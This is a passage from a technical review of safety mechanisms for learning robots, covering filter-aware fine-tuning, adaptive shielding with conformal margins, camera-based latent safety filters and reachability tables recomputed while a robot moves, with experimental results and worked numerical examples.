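A safety filter can also cause problems for a policy that was trained without it. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) studies humanoid robots whose policy follows a given motion, such as one recorded from a person. A filter based on control barrier functions adjusts the motor commands to keep the body away from obstacles.

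Suppose the given motion takes the robot's hand through a ball. The filter holds the hand back, so the hand falls behind the motion, and the policy commands the same reach again. The arm can begin to shake, and the corrections can upset the robot's balance. The policy has no input for the ball's position, so it cannot adjust its path in advance.

The CoFiT method leaves the filter unchanged and fine-tunes the policy in simulation with the filter switched on. The policy receives information that the filter already calculates about the nearest constraint, including the distance to it, the speed of approach and the changes in action that would move the robot away. The policy also receives a history of recent corrections, and training penalises it for commands that need large corrections or would break a constraint.

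The researchers fine-tuned two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC. The table gives the percentage of time the simulated robot violated a constraint. The filter was on in every test, so only the training differs.

| Training | TWIST2 | SONIC |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 23.8 | 20.5 |
| Filter on | 19.3 | 14.2 |
| Filter on, with penalties | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Filter on, with constraint information | 5.0 | 12.4 |
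| CoFiT (all of these) | 1.7 | 11.3 |

For TWIST2, most of the improvement came from the information about constraints, and switching the filter on during training helped only a little. SONIC improved much less and followed the given motion less accurately. Its average position error rose from 7.1 to 13.1 centimetres, though most of that increase appeared as soon as it trained with the filter on.

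A real Unitree G1 humanoid had to reach past a basketball, with ten trials for each version. With TWIST2, CoFiT reduced the time in violation from 46.9 to 8.1 percent. Operators had to use the emergency stop in five of the ten trials without CoFiT because the robot thrashed violently, and in none with it. With SONIC, the time in violation fell from 7.6 to 5.2 percent, and neither version needed an emergency stop. The comparison policies had trained with the filter off, so these trials do not show how much better CoFiT is than simply training with the filter on.

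Here the policy needed retraining even though nothing was wrong with the filter. CoFiT also makes the policy depend on the filter's calculations, so if the robot changed and the filter's model became outdated, the policy would receive wrong information too.

### When the trigger comes too late

A fixed trigger works only if the recovery policy can still save the robot from the states where it takes over. Yang and colleagues based their first version of the trigger set on the capture point, the place where a robot has to put its foot to come to a stop. In a simple model of balance, the distance from the body to this point is

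v · √(z/g),

where v is the robot's speed, z is the height of its centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

For a robot of about the A1's size, with its centre of mass 0.25 metres above the ground, the capture point is 0.08 metres away at the sideways speed limit of 0.5 metres per second. This is within the 0.1 metres that the researchers allowed for the A1. If damage to a leg reduced its sideways reach to 0.05 metres, the robot could stop only from speeds up to 0.31 metres per second. The trigger would still not activate the recovery policy until 0.5 metres per second, which may be too late to prevent a fall.

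An engineer could lower the limit without retraining anything, but in the simulated catwalk task, halving the limits on sideways speed and rolling doubled the use of the recovery policy and cut the reward from 1,575 to 677. Falls decreased from 335 to 275, a difference within the variation between runs.

A new task can also make recovery harder, even if the robot has not changed. While learning to pace, moving both legs on the same side together, the simulated robot fell in 9.5 percent of training episodes, compared with 2.5 percent for the catwalk. The researchers attribute this partly to the sudden change of gait when the recovery policy takes over.

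### Tests with altered robots

No test of these three methods added a load to the robot or damaged it after the safety mechanism was ready. Moving SLowRL from simulation to a real robot changes the dynamics, but the recovery policy was trained with random variations meant to cover that kind of change.

Ju, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Continue, Abort, or Fall*, tested fixed recovery policies in simulation under larger changes. Their humanoid performs a front flip and has two backups: an abort policy for landing on its feet, and a protective-fall policy for shielding its head and hands when a fall is unavoidable. The researchers increased the random variation in the simulated physics to two and four times the level used in training. The table gives success rates in percent.

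| Variation | Completing the flip | Landing on its feet | Protecting its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two times | 86 | 89 | 98 |
| Four times | 15 | 62 | 96 |

The backups kept working under changes that ruined the flip, but the abort policy failed in 38 percent of cases at the highest level of change. A recovery policy that has to keep the robot on its feet, as in SLowRL, is closer to the abort policy than to the protective fall.

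The same study supports keeping the backups fixed when only the task policy changes. The researchers combined these backups with 16 versions of a new flip policy, saved at different stages of its training, and the robot's head stayed protected throughout. According to the paper, a new task policy requires retraining only the network that predicts whether the flip will fail.

In *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Li, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary walking policy on a real Go2 with a heavy load or a partly locked leg. The policy's inputs include a description of the robot, and its training had covered loads of up to 7 kilograms. The researchers ran the policy with the standard description and with one that a second network estimated from the last 0.4 seconds of movement, keeping the policy's weights frozen in both cases. The table gives the number of successful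 trials out of ten.

| Change to the robot | Standard description | Estimated description |
|---|---|---|
| Load of 2.5 kg | 3 | 7 |
| Load of 5 kg | 0 | 5 |
| Front leg limited to 30% of its range | 2 | 8 |
| Front leg limited to 10% of its range | 0 | 3 |

Varied training was therefore not enough when the policy had the wrong description of its own body. SLowRL's recovery policy might not fail with the same load, since a policy trained without such a description may learn to move more cautiously. Smaller changes may be harmless. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) reports that a real humanoid could recover from falls while carrying 2.7 kilograms, even on a slippery floor.

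*Safe Control of Quadruped in Varying Dynamics via Safety Index Adaptation* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest failure of a fixed safety mechanism on an altered robot. A Go2 had to avoid obstacles while carrying up to 5.9 kilograms. A coefficient in its safety filter determined how early the filter reacted as the robot approached an obstacle. With the coefficient for an unloaded robot, 11 of 15 runs succeeded, and the failures included collisions and a fall. When the researchers recalculated the coefficient for each load, all 23 runs succeeded. The coefficient rose only from 0.61 to 0.68 for the heaviest load, but the researchers had measured the effect of each load beforehand. The robot's main controller was conventional and did not learn.

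None of these tests combined a physically altered robot, a policy that was still learning, and a fixed recovery policy. Until someone runs such a test, external support is a safer choice for learning after a major change. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds a humanoid upright while it learns to walk on a treadmill. The arm gradually reduces its support and lifts the humanoid back up when it leans too far. This protection does not depend on the humanoid's own legs, but it works only where the arm can reach.

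## A shield that adjusts to changed dynamics without retraining

Yun and colleagues made a walking robot's safety filter work under heavy loads, but they had to measure the effect of each load beforehand. That is often impossible, because a robot usually has no sensor for the friction of a floor, the mass of a parcel or the wear in a motor, all of which change how it responds to commands. In *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025) present a safety layer that re-estimates such hidden changes from the robot's recent movements, without retraining. The January 2026 revision is titled *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*.

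### A family of models instead of one

The layer's model is a function encoder. It consists of several neural networks g₁, …, gₖ, called basis functions, which all take the state and the action as input. The model predicts the outcome of an action with a weighted sum of their outputs:

b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + … + bₖgₖ(s, a).

The weights b₁, …, bₖ are the same for every state and action, but they differ between, say, a loaded robot and an empty one.

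For pre-training, Kwon and colleagues recorded 1,000 simulated episodes of 1,000 steps, with varying gravity, mass, damping and friction. The training software finds the best-fitting weights for each setting, then adjusts the networks to reduce the average remaining error over all settings. After that the networks stay fixed. *Zero-Shot Transfer of Neural ODEs* (2024) explains that the model can reproduce any dynamics that are a weighted sum of the basis functions, once software has found the weights from new data. Kwon and colleagues used three basis functions for wheeled robots and five for the HalfCheetah.

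Real basis functions have no simple formula, but suppose training had produced two simple ones for a small wheeled robot with speed v and motor command a. The function g₁ = a represents the push of the motor, and g₂ = −v represents drag. On dry concrete their weights are 0.5 and 0.1, so the speed changes by 0.5a − 0.1v each time step. The robot then drives onto ice, and its sensors record three transitions.

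| Speed (m/s) | Command | Change predicted with the old weights | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Each row gives an equation for the new weights: b₁ = 0.20, −2b₂ = −0.10 and b₁ − 2b₂ = 0.13. No pair of weights satisfies all three, because the measurements contain noise. A least-squares fit finds the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is b₁ = 0.21 and b₂ = 0.045. This pair misses each measurement by 0.01.

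The old weights predict that full braking at 2 metres per second slows the robot by 0.7 metres per second in one step. The new weights predict a slowdown of only 0.3, so a safety layer with the old weights would brake far too late. The fit is fast because it solves for only k numbers, however many transitions the robot has recorded. The policy also receives the weights, so it can learn to drive differently on ice.

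### A margin from past errors

Even with good weights, the predictions are slightly wrong. Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin that the next error will probably not exceed. To keep the chance of exceeding it at or below δ, software sorts the last t errors from smallest to largest and sets the margin to the one in position (t + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 100 errors and δ = 2 percent, that is position 99, the second-largest error.

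The margin in *CAPSULE* requires normally distributed errors, whereas this one requires exchangeable errors, meaning that every ordering of the past errors and the next one is equally likely. A moving robot's errors are not exchangeable, because its policy keeps taking it into different states. The first version of the paper treated the data within an episode as exchangeable, but the revision states that they are not.

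The shield therefore uses adaptive conformal prediction, a method from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It replaces the fixed δ with a working value δₜ and updates it after every step:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + η(δ − missₜ).

Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and η is a small step size. With δ = 0.02 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers δₜ by 0.0098, which widens the margin. Every step without a miss raises δₜ by 0.0002. Since 49 such steps cancel one miss, about one step in 50 is a miss over a long period, regardless of the data. The method controls only this long-run frequency and gives no assurance about any particular step. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) combines the same method with a learned filter based on Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

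### Choosing among sampled actions

At each step, the shield first checks the distance to the nearest obstacle. If it is greater than the robot could cover in one step, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield draws several candidate actions from the policy, for example ten, and predicts the next state for each. It then gives each candidate a score:

predicted distance to the nearest obstacle − required distance − 2Γ,

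where Γ is the conformal margin. The margin counts twice because the predicted positions of the robot and the obstacle could both be wrong by Γ.

Suppose the required distance is 0.20 metres and Γ is 0.03. Three candidates with predicted distances of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.22 metres score 0.09, 0.01 and −0.04. The shield discards the third and picks at random among the highest-scoring of the others. If no candidate has a positive score, it picks the highest-scoring one.

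Unlike action projection, this shield can choose only from the actions the policy proposes, so it may miss a safe one. It also looks just one step ahead, like the 2018 layer. Kwon and colleagues rely on the policy's training to cover longer-term risks. They add a bonus to the value of each action, and the bonus is smaller when the estimate of future violations is high. The bonus has a fixed range, so it cannot dominate the reward.

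### What the theorem promises

Let the cost be 1 in a step with a violation and 0 otherwise. Kwon and colleagues prove that the average cost over an unlimited number of steps is at most

δ + ε̄(1 − δ),

where δ is the permitted probability that the prediction error exceeds the margin, and ε̄ is the long-run share of steps in which no action has a positive score. If an action always passes, the bound is δ. With δ = 2 percent, that still allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If no action passes in 5 percent of steps, the bound rises to 6.9 percent. The theorem therefore does not promise zero violations, and it does not limit how serious a violation can be. It also states that the shielded policy earns the highest possible reward, but the published proof deals only with the cost.

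The proof assumes that the shield draws enough candidates to find a safe action whenever one exists. It also assumes that the error stays within the margin with probability 1 − δ at every step, which adaptive conformal prediction does not ensure. This second gap barely changes the bound on the long-run violation rate. A violation requires either an error outside the margin or a step in which no action passes, so the long-run rate cannot exceed δ + ε̄.

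A bigger difficulty is that real episodes have a finite length. In the first 100 steps of each episode, the shield collects errors and applies no conformal margin. These steps don't affect an average over unlimited time, but they are a tenth of a 1,000-step episode, and they come when the robot has the least information about its new dynamics.

### Simulated robots with hidden differences

Kwon and colleagues tested the shield on the Point and Car robots from Safety Gymnasium. The robots had to reach a goal, press a button, push an object or drive in a circle while avoiding hazards or staying inside a boundary. Gravity, friction and similar properties varied between episodes. In the June 2025 version, they ranged from 0.25 to 1.75 times their standard values during training. The tests on unfamiliar dynamics used 0.1 to 0.25 or 1.75 to 2.5 times the standard values and included more obstacles.

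The baselines were TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag, USL and CPO, another constrained reinforcement learning algorithm. They all received the true values of the hidden properties, which Adaptive Shielding had to infer. Variation is hard to handle even with this help. When the researchers ran six existing algorithms on the Point robot, changing the properties in every episode lowered the total return from 25.87 to 16.49 and raised the total cost from 18.0 to 38.41.

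On unfamiliar dynamics, the shield and safety bonus together gave one of the best combinations of reward and safety in every task. TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag earned high rewards but had many violations, CPO had few violations but often earned little reward, and USL was inconsistent. On a HalfCheetah with 14 hidden properties, such as the lengths of its body segments, the method also outperformed a baseline that had access to the true values of those properties. The paper plots these results without exact figures.

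The January 2026 revision gives figures for the dynamics used in training. The table shows the percentage of time steps with a violation and the average return near the end of training, for PPO-Lag alone and with the additions. The shield sampled ten candidates.

| Task | Violations, PPO-Lag | Violations, with bonus | Violations, with bonus and shield | Return, PPO-Lag | Return, with bonus and shield |
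|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goal | 3.35 | 2.79 | 2.86 | 18.20 | 18.38 |
| Point, button | 2.94 | 2.44 | 2.87 | 10.83 | 10.18 |
| Point, push | 1.15 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Point, circle | 13.38 | 2.15 | 2.42 | 30.90 | 27.34 |
| Car, goal | 3.36 | 3.60 | 3.79 | 15.85 | 16.87 |
| Car, button | 3.58 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 8.62 | 7.62 |
| Car, push | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Car, circle | 2.57 | 1.74 | 1.01 | 11.48 | 10.15 |

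The full method had fewer violations than PPO-Lag in seven of the eight tasks, but much of the improvement came from the bonus. With ten candidates, adding the shield to the bonus reduced violations in only two tasks and increased them in six. With 20 candidates, it reduced them in five. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. When built on RCPO instead of PPO-Lag, the full method with ten candidates had fewer violations than RCPO in four tasks and more in the other four.

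Kwon and colleagues found no consistent effect of the number of candidates. They attribute this to random sampling and large prediction errors, which can make the shield choose the wrong action. The shield's results were better in the June version, which started from TRPO. Even without the bonus, the shield reduced violations compared with the baselines, though less than the shield and bonus did together.

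On 200 episodes with unfamiliar dynamics, the function encoder inferred the hidden properties well enough to predict the next state about as accurately as two networks that were given the true values. The researchers also tried a transformer, a network that reads the robot's recent history as a sequence. It was less stable, and robots whose shield used it earned lower returns and committed more violations.

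The full method took between 9 percent less and 14 percent more time per episode than TRPO-Lag. The extra time is small because the robot was close enough to a hazard to need the full check in only 6 to 23 percent of steps.

Clearer evidence for the shield itself comes from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. In each patient group, they trained on one patient and tested on nine others. Policies that had met the safety limits in training often broke them on the new patients, and time in the healthy glucose range fell by more than 10 percent. They then added a shield whose basis weights adapt to each patient, which increased time in the healthy range and lowered the clinical risk score. The policies were the same with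 and without the shield, so the shield must have caused the improvement.

### The delay before a change shows

In all of the robot tests, the hidden properties stayed constant throughout each episode, so the tests do not cover a robot that hits a patch of ice halfway through its route. If that robot has driven 1,000 steps on concrete and 50 on ice, less than 5 percent of its data come from the ice. A fit that counts every transition equally would then produce weights that still mostly describe concrete.

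*Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) suggested a remedy for function encoders, and Ward, Etter and colleagues (2025) put it into practice in *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time*. They use recursive least squares, which updates the weights after every measurement, with a forgetting factor that reduces the influence of old data. With a factor of 0.95, for instance, a measurement from 50 steps ago counts 8 percent as much as a new one.

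In a simple simulated system, the method needed about 50 measurements, or 5 seconds, to become accurate again after a change. It took about as long to learn the dynamics of simulated ice from scratch. A robot travelling at 2 metres per second covers 10 metres in 5 seconds. A meta-learning method that adjusts the network weights was much slower. In the simple system, its predictions were only 4 percent better than those of a network that never changed.

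Ward and colleagues also drove a Clearpath Jackal, a small four-wheeled robot, around cardboard boxes at an ice rink with a patch of turf on the ice. Their method predicted the robot's movements more accurately than a fixed network did. But the robot also stayed under control with the fixed network, because the planning software could tolerate the network's errors at moderate speed.

A shorter memory reduces the delay. The filter of AL-Sunni and colleagues scores its candidate models on only the last three to five movements, which takes 0.1 seconds or less. They tested it with a fan blowing a small drone towards an obstacle as it flew past. With the filter, the drone never entered the forbidden zone in eight flights, whereas with a fixed model it entered in six of eight. The filter also kept the drone safe when the researchers cut loose a swinging load mid-flight. In these flights it had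 only two unknown forces to estimate. A shorter memory is also more sensitive to noise, and with a memory of one movement, a single bad measurement can make the filter choose the wrong model. A robot that can measure the change directly, for example with a wind sensor, avoids this trade-off.

A robot driving at a steady speed can't detect some changes in its dynamics, however long it waits. In the earlier example, the robot on concrete holds a speed of 2.5 metres per second with a command of 0.5, since 0.5 × 0.5 equals 0.1 × 2.5. With the weights fitted on ice, the same command changes its speed by less than 0.01 metres per second in a step. The robot can learn only the ratio of the two weights from steady driving, and that ratio has hardly changed. Yet full braking takes off 0.32 metres per second in a step on ice, compared with 0.75 on concrete. The conformal margin also stays small, because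 it is based on errors made during steady driving, which are small. The robot would have to brake or accelerate to discover the change, preferably before it gets near an obstacle.

### Changes outside the family

A property outside the training range is not necessarily a problem. If stronger friction only scales up the drag term, the fit can account for it with a larger weight. This may be why the shield worked with friction and mass well outside that range.

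According to *Function Encoders* (2025), training finds the set of weighted sums that comes closest to covering the training dynamics. A new kind of effect can produce dynamics outside that set. A least-squares fit then returns the closest match on the available data, but that match may be poor elsewhere.

Suppose the robot is back on concrete but rolling down a slope, which adds 0.2 metres per second to its speed in every step. Neither basis function can represent a constant push. At 2 metres per second, drag and slope cancel out, so the robot coasts at a constant speed, and a full command adds 0.5 metres per second. The weights 0.5 and 0 fit these measurements perfectly, but they also predict that a stopped robot with its motor off will stay put, when in fact it will roll away.

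Once the robot slows down, the errors appear and the margin widens. The wider margin helps only while some action still passes the check. If the errors are so large that no action passes, the shield picks the action with the highest score according to a model that is wrong. In the theorem, ε̄ and the bound then both approach 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

A large error that remains after fitting is a warning that the models may be missing an effect. When AL-Sunni and colleagues simulated a drone with an unknown load, a small set of candidate models that did not include the load kept making large errors. Adding models with different loads reduced the errors. With a function encoder, the equivalent fix is to train new basis functions on data that include the new effect.

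## Camera-based safety filters facing new hazards and unfamiliar scenes

Most of the safety layers described so far need measured quantities, such as a robot's speed or its distance to a wall. Some failures, such as spilling a bag or toppling a stack of blocks, are easy to see in a camera image but hard to express in such measurements. Latent safety filters learn to avoid these failures directly from images. They require pre-training several large networks instead of one small network per constraint, and it is harder to find out what those networks have failed to learn.

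### A safety filter inside a world model

A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains almost 200,000 numbers. A world model compresses images into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A computer can repeat this prediction to simulate many steps without moving the robot.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter for a robot arm that plays Jenga. The arm has to pull a block out of a tower and place it on top. Their world model compresses the images from two cameras into 1,536 numbers. Training had three stages:

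- The researchers recorded 720 runs, of which 480 succeeded, 90 failed and 150 were random movements that touched nothing. They labelled the moments of failure.
- They trained the world model on these recordings, together with a classifier that recognises a failure from the latent state.
- A reinforcement learning algorithm practised inside the world model. It learned a safety value function for latent states and a safety policy that chooses the evasive actions.

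On the robot, the filter predicts the latent state that the task policy's action would lead to. If that state's safety value is above a small margin, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over.

### Gaps that are hard to see

Ninety failed runs cannot cover every way a tower can fall, and a world model's predictions can be badly wrong where it has no data. In one of Seo and colleagues' simulations, a car drove into a forbidden region that was missing from the recordings. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions rates the dangerous action as safe.

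A world model can also leave out something that the camera shows clearly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) placed a block in a simulated maze that a ball had to roll through. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter built on an ordinary world model gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

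In the usual test, the filter accepted 1.8 percent of dangerous actions, close to the roughly 2 percent the researchers had set. That test did not reveal how often the filter missed danger from the block, because most of the danger came from the maze's walls. Among the actions that were dangerous because of the block, the filter accepted 15.3 percent. When Mootz and colleagues added a separate image encoder trained only to predict danger, that figure fell to 2.9 percent, and the filter rejected about half as many safe actions as before.

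More training does not help if the camera cannot record the hazard. In a simulation from *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot overheats on a hot plate but looks burnt in ordinary colour images only after it leaves the plate. The safety policy learned to keep the robot there, because then no image showed a failure.

### UNISafe: treating the unfamiliar as a failure

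Seo and colleagues built UNISafe, a filter that avoids situations its world model has not learned. They trained five extra networks to predict the next latent state. Each network outputs a prediction and an estimate of how widely the real outcome will scatter around it. If the predictions differ by more than this scatter can explain, the world model probably lacks data for that situation.

The measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Rényi divergence. For two networks whose predictions of a single number differ by Δ, and which both expect a standard deviation of σ, it equals

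−log[ (1 + e^(−Δ²/(4σ²))) / 2 ].

If the predictions differ by 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the divergence is 0.38. If σ is 0.5, it is only 0.02, because ordinary noise could account for the difference.

UNISafe then changes the definition of failure. Let ℓ(z) be the classifier's safety margin in latent state z, which is negative for a known failure, and let u be the disagreement about the step that led there. The new margin is

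min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where ε is a threshold and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if the disagreement exceeds the threshold. Because the value function looks ahead, the filter also avoids states that would later force the robot into unfamiliar ones.

For Jenga, Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, using 30 calibration runs held out from training. This gives at least a 90 percent chance that, in a new run of the same kind, no more than a tenth of the steps will count as unfamiliar.

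This limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee that the filter will detect an unfamiliar situation, because the calibration runs contain none. Detection also depends heavily on the threshold. In a test with a simulated car, raising it by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states the filter recognised from 95 to 43 percent.

If even the safety policy's action would lead to an unfamiliar situation, UNISafe stops the robot so that a person can help. It kept working when the Jenga block was a different colour, and it stopped the robot when the scene looked very different from the training images. This fallback suits an arm beside a tower, which can stop safely at almost any moment, but not a drone or a robot in mid-stride.

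### Fewer failures, more unfinished runs

The researchers compared UNISafe with LatentSafe, which was trained on the same data but avoids only known failures. A simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. A harder version varied the blocks' size, weight and friction. The table gives percentages.

| Version | Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
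|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard | LatentSafe | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Standard | UNISafe | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Harder | None | 48 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder | LatentSafe | 51 | 49 | 0 | 16 |
| Harder | UNISafe | 64 | 22 | 14 | 40 |

UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it overrode the task policy in about four out of ten steps, and more of its runs timed out. With a different task policy, learned from demonstrations, UNISafe left 28 percent of runs unfinished in the standard version, compared with 7 percent for LatentSafe. Seo and colleagues do not say whether the training data already included the harder blocks, so the lower rows may not show how well the filter handles dynamics absent from its training.

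A real robot replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had made a Jenga tower collapse. The tower still fell in 82 percent of the replays with the LatentSafe safety filter and in 8 percent with UNISafe. Because the test included only sequences that had ended in collapse, it could not measure how often UNISafe interrupts actions that would have left the tower standing.

UNISafe's advantage over LatentSafe shrinks as the training data improve. For the simulated car, the researchers combined 1,000 safe runs with varying numbers of random runs, some of which ended in failure. They scored each filter by averaging its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states. Without any random runs, UNISafe scored 84 percent and LatentSafe 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. With 500 random runs, both scored 97 percent. UNISafe's caution is therefore a substitute for missing data, and recovering the lost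 performance requires collecting more data and retraining. This also applies to Jenga, where UNISafe can detect a completely different arrangement of blocks but cannot reliably protect the tower.

### AnySafe: choosing the constraint with a picture

Sometimes the robot and its surroundings stay the same, but the user wants the robot to avoid something different. A robot that sweeps small objects across a table may have to keep them out of one area in the morning and collect them there in the afternoon. LatentSafe would need a new classifier and value function, because the old constraint is built into both. In *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025), the user instead gives the filter a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as objects lying in the forbidden area.

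The world model converts the picture into a latent state z_c, which becomes an extra input to the value function and the safety policy. A small network called the projector measures how similar the current state is to z_c. The researchers trained it on images labelled with the objects' positions, so that two images count as similar if the objects are in similar places. The safety margin shrinks as the two states become more similar.

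For each practice run inside the world model, the training software picks a random image from the recordings and treats it as the outcome to avoid. The value function therefore learns many constraints at once and can interpolate between them. When the user supplies a new picture, none of the weights change.

The user can also change the similarity threshold without retraining. The value function gives the worst margin the robot will reach. If a stricter threshold reduces every margin by the same amount, the worst margin falls by that amount too, so the filter can compare the old value with the new threshold. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for a perfectly learned value function.

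Researchers tested AnySafe on a simulated car with 50 different pictures. Its safety policy succeeded in 92.4 percent of runs that started from states where the car could still avoid the forbidden region, compared with 90.8 percent for a filter trained for one fixed region. However, AnySafe's value function was less accurate and classified 8.2 percent of unsafe states as safe, compared with 4.1 percent for the fixed filter. When the researchers trained AnySafe on only nine typical constraints and used the closest one at run time, this error rate rose to 22.1 percent.

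AnySafe was tested on a real Franka arm by replaying 30 sweeps that had pushed objects towards the forbidden area shown in a picture. With AnySafe, the objects were too close to that area in less than 2 percent of the recorded states. The arm also succeeded more often than with three fixed filters, each trained for a different area, although the paper plots the success rates without exact figures. The fixed filters were at a disadvantage because the forbidden area could lie between the areas they were trained on. In one such case, AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

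This flexibility takes more preparation. For the sweeping task, AnySafe used 1,300 recorded runs, 300 of them labelled with the objects' positions, and another 4,000 labelled images to set the threshold. It is also limited to the kinds of images in the world model's training data, so a user can move the forbidden area but cannot expect the filter to protect a glass of water if the recordings never included one.

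Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, replace the picture with a written instruction, such as not to collide with a particular object. A single filter reduced violations in pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks. It worked only partly for new constraints of the same types it had trained on.

### When the world model is confidently wrong

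UNISafe gives up some performance to avoid situations its world model has not learned, and AnySafe needs more training so that it can handle a range of constraints later. Both filters keep their world model fixed, and neither is designed for a robot that starts to respond differently to the same commands.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) tested UNISafe on a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone absent from the training data. The disagreement barely changed when the car entered the zone, as with the changed friction in *Nothing to Disagree About*, and it stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

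Cao and Bansal's own filter compares each predicted latent state with the one that the world model infers from the next camera image. It uses recent prediction errors to set a region around its next prediction, and rates the action by the lowest safety value in that region. This method also adapts without changing any weights. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

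Another test used a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best of the earlier filters, a group that included UNISafe, prevented only half as many failed throws as the new one. UNISafe did well when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because that action was unlike anything in the training data. The new filter can react only after its predictions have started to go wrong, and its region has a maximum size, so it cannot make up for a very inaccurate world model.

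Caution alone may not be enough when a filter has to work in surroundings that look different from its training images. In *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion*, Li (2026) trained filters in simulation and moved them to a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk past a bin in its way. With a filter that used only camera images and a world model, the robot hit the bin in eight of ten trials.

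Li then steered the robot by remote control for 157 runs and used the recordings to retrain the value function and the safety policy, but kept the image encoder fixed. A laser scanner measured the distance to the bin, and anything closer than a metre counted as unsafe, so the recordings could include examples of danger without a collision. With the retrained camera filter, the robot hit the bin in four of ten trials. For filters that used the laser scanner with or instead of the camera, retraining reduced collisions from two in ten trials to one. Ten trials per filter is a small sample, but the camera filter, which had the most room to improve, was still the least safe after retraining.

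## Safe sets recomputed while a robot drives or flies

The camera filters store their safety value function in a neural network, so changing it requires more training. If a robot's state is just a few numbers and its equations of motion are known, software can instead store the function as a table, with one value for each combination of position, speed and heading, and recompute the table while the robot moves. Tonkens and colleagues did this in February 2026 on a ground vehicle and a small quadcopter. A trained network can supply the first version of the table, but its weights don't change after that.

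### Working backwards on a grid

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability starts by treating every state that is not already a failure as safe. It then goes through the states repeatedly, lowering a state's value if every action from it leads to a lower value, until the values stop changing.

For example, a robot drives towards a wall along a row of cells at a speed of 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. In each step it moves forward by its current speed, and it can then change that speed by 1. The value of a state starts as the distance to the wall, and a negative value means the robot has hit it. In each round, the software replaces the value with the lower of the distance to the wall and the best value the robot can reach in one step. The best action here is always to brake. The table shows the values for a robot 5 cells from the wall.

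| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

At speed 3 the robot needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop, one more than it has. The first two rounds don't detect this because each round extends the calculation by only one step. A fourth round would change nothing, so the calculation has converged, and the safe set contains every state with a value of zero or more.

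For a real robot, the update is

new h(s) = min{ ℓ(s), h(s) + Δ · r(s) }.

Here ℓ(s) is the margin to the nearest failure, such as the distance to an obstacle, and Δ is a short time step. r(s) is the rate at which h changes if the robot takes its best action against the worst disturbance the model allows, such as a gust of wind. When r(s) is negative, the value goes down.

The software has to do this for every cell in a grid. With 50 grid points per variable, the grid has 6.25 million cells for a robot with four state variables and 15.6 billion for one with six.

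### RefineCBF: starting from the old values

Suppose an obstacle appears two cells in front of the wall. Restarting the computation from scratch would reset every value to the distance to the new obstacle. The robot 5 cells from the wall at speed 3 would get a value of 3, and the computation would take two rounds to rediscover that the robot cannot stop, which the old table already showed.

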